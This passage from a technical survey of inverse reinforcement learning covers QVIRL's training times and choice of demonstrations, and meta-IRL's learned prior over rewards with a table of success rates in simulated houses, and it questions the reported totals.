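Outside the small grids, Bajgar and colleagues measured returns and action likelihoods, not the coverage of the reward intervals. A method can predict actions well and still have reward intervals that are too narrow. The true reward is known in the spacecraft simulator, so coverage could be measured there. The experiments also don't compare QVIRL with GPIRL or Deep MaxEnt IRL, so they don't show how much it improves on either original method.

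Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for everything except the Atari games. Those ran on a graphics processor and took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. These times make it feasible to retrain whenever a new demonstration arrives.

### Choosing the next demonstration

QVIRL's distribution over action values can be used to choose where the expert should demonstrate next. On the random grids, Bajgar and colleagues let each method request up to 30 short demonstrations, each starting from the cell expected to give the most information about the reward. QVIRL learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, probably because new data hardly changed its uncertainty.

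In the spacecraft task, QVIRL began with one full demonstration and then requested ten-step segments, each starting from one of 100 candidate states. Choosing these states by information about the reward or by the risk of a large loss did substantially better than choosing them at random. Levine and colleagues had suggested this other use of uncertainty for GPs, and QVIRL applied it to a task with eight continuous state variables. The expert was a trained network that could start from any requested state, which is much harder to arrange with a human pilot.

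### A prior learned from other tasks

A network can also learn from few demonstrations if it begins with better weights. In Milton Keynes, Wulfmeier and colleagues obtained such weights by pretraining on a hand-made cost map. Meta-IRL obtains them from demonstrations of other tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting weights $\theta$ from which a short round of Deep MaxEnt IRL works well. For each training task, the method

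1. takes a gradient step from $\theta$ on a few of the task's demonstrations, which gives task-specific weights $\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{few}}(\theta)$, where $L$ is the negative log-likelihood and $\alpha$ the step size;
2. measures the loss of $\phi$ on other demonstrations of the same task;
3. changes $\theta$ to reduce that second loss.

Step 3 has to account for how a change in $\theta$ alters the gradient step, including its effect on the planned behaviour. This makes training more complicated than ordinary pretraining, which fits one reward to all the tasks on average.

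For a linear model with a quadratic loss, taking a few gradient steps from $\theta$ amounts to MAP estimation with a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$, whereas weight decay centres the prior on zero. Xu and colleagues call the analogy coarse for deep networks, but the starting weights still favour some rewards over others.

They tested the method in simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The agent had either to walk to an object or room, or to pick up an object and carry it somewhere else. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

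| Starting weights | Walk, known houses | Carry, known houses | Walk, new houses | Carry, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.9 | 42.4 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 83.7 | 37.3 | 89.7 | 38.3 |
| Meta-IRL | 90.7 | 52.3 | 91.0 | 56.3 |

Meta-IRL helped mainly with the harder carrying tasks, while ordinary pretraining did worse than starting from random weights. Across both types of task, Xu and colleagues report that meta-IRL succeeded 77.3% of the time in known houses, against 65.4% for random weights, and 82.6% of the time in new ones, against 76.5%. The totals for meta-IRL look too high. The mix of tasks implied by the other rows of the results table would give about 72% and 80%, roughly halving the overall gain over random weights.

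In a second test, on maps built from video game images, meta-IRL had a much lower expected value difference than training from random weights when given fewer than ten demonstrations, but training from random weights caught up at 20 or more. Meta-IRL can learn a new task from few demonstrations only if demonstrations of related tasks have already been collected. It also still produces a single reward without uncertainty estimates, and Xu and colleagues leave a fully probabilistic version to future work.

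Meta-IRL also needs access to the environments of the earlier tasks, because it has to plan in them during training. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) points out that this is often unrealistic. For example, one may have recordings of robots cleaning rooms with many arrangements of furniture, but no practical way to recreate those rooms. Its method uses only the recordings to learn what expert behaviour on related tasks has in common. It then adds a second reward term that estimates how far the agent has strayed from the states an expert would visit. This term guides the agent's recovery in states that the few demonstrations of the new task don't cover.
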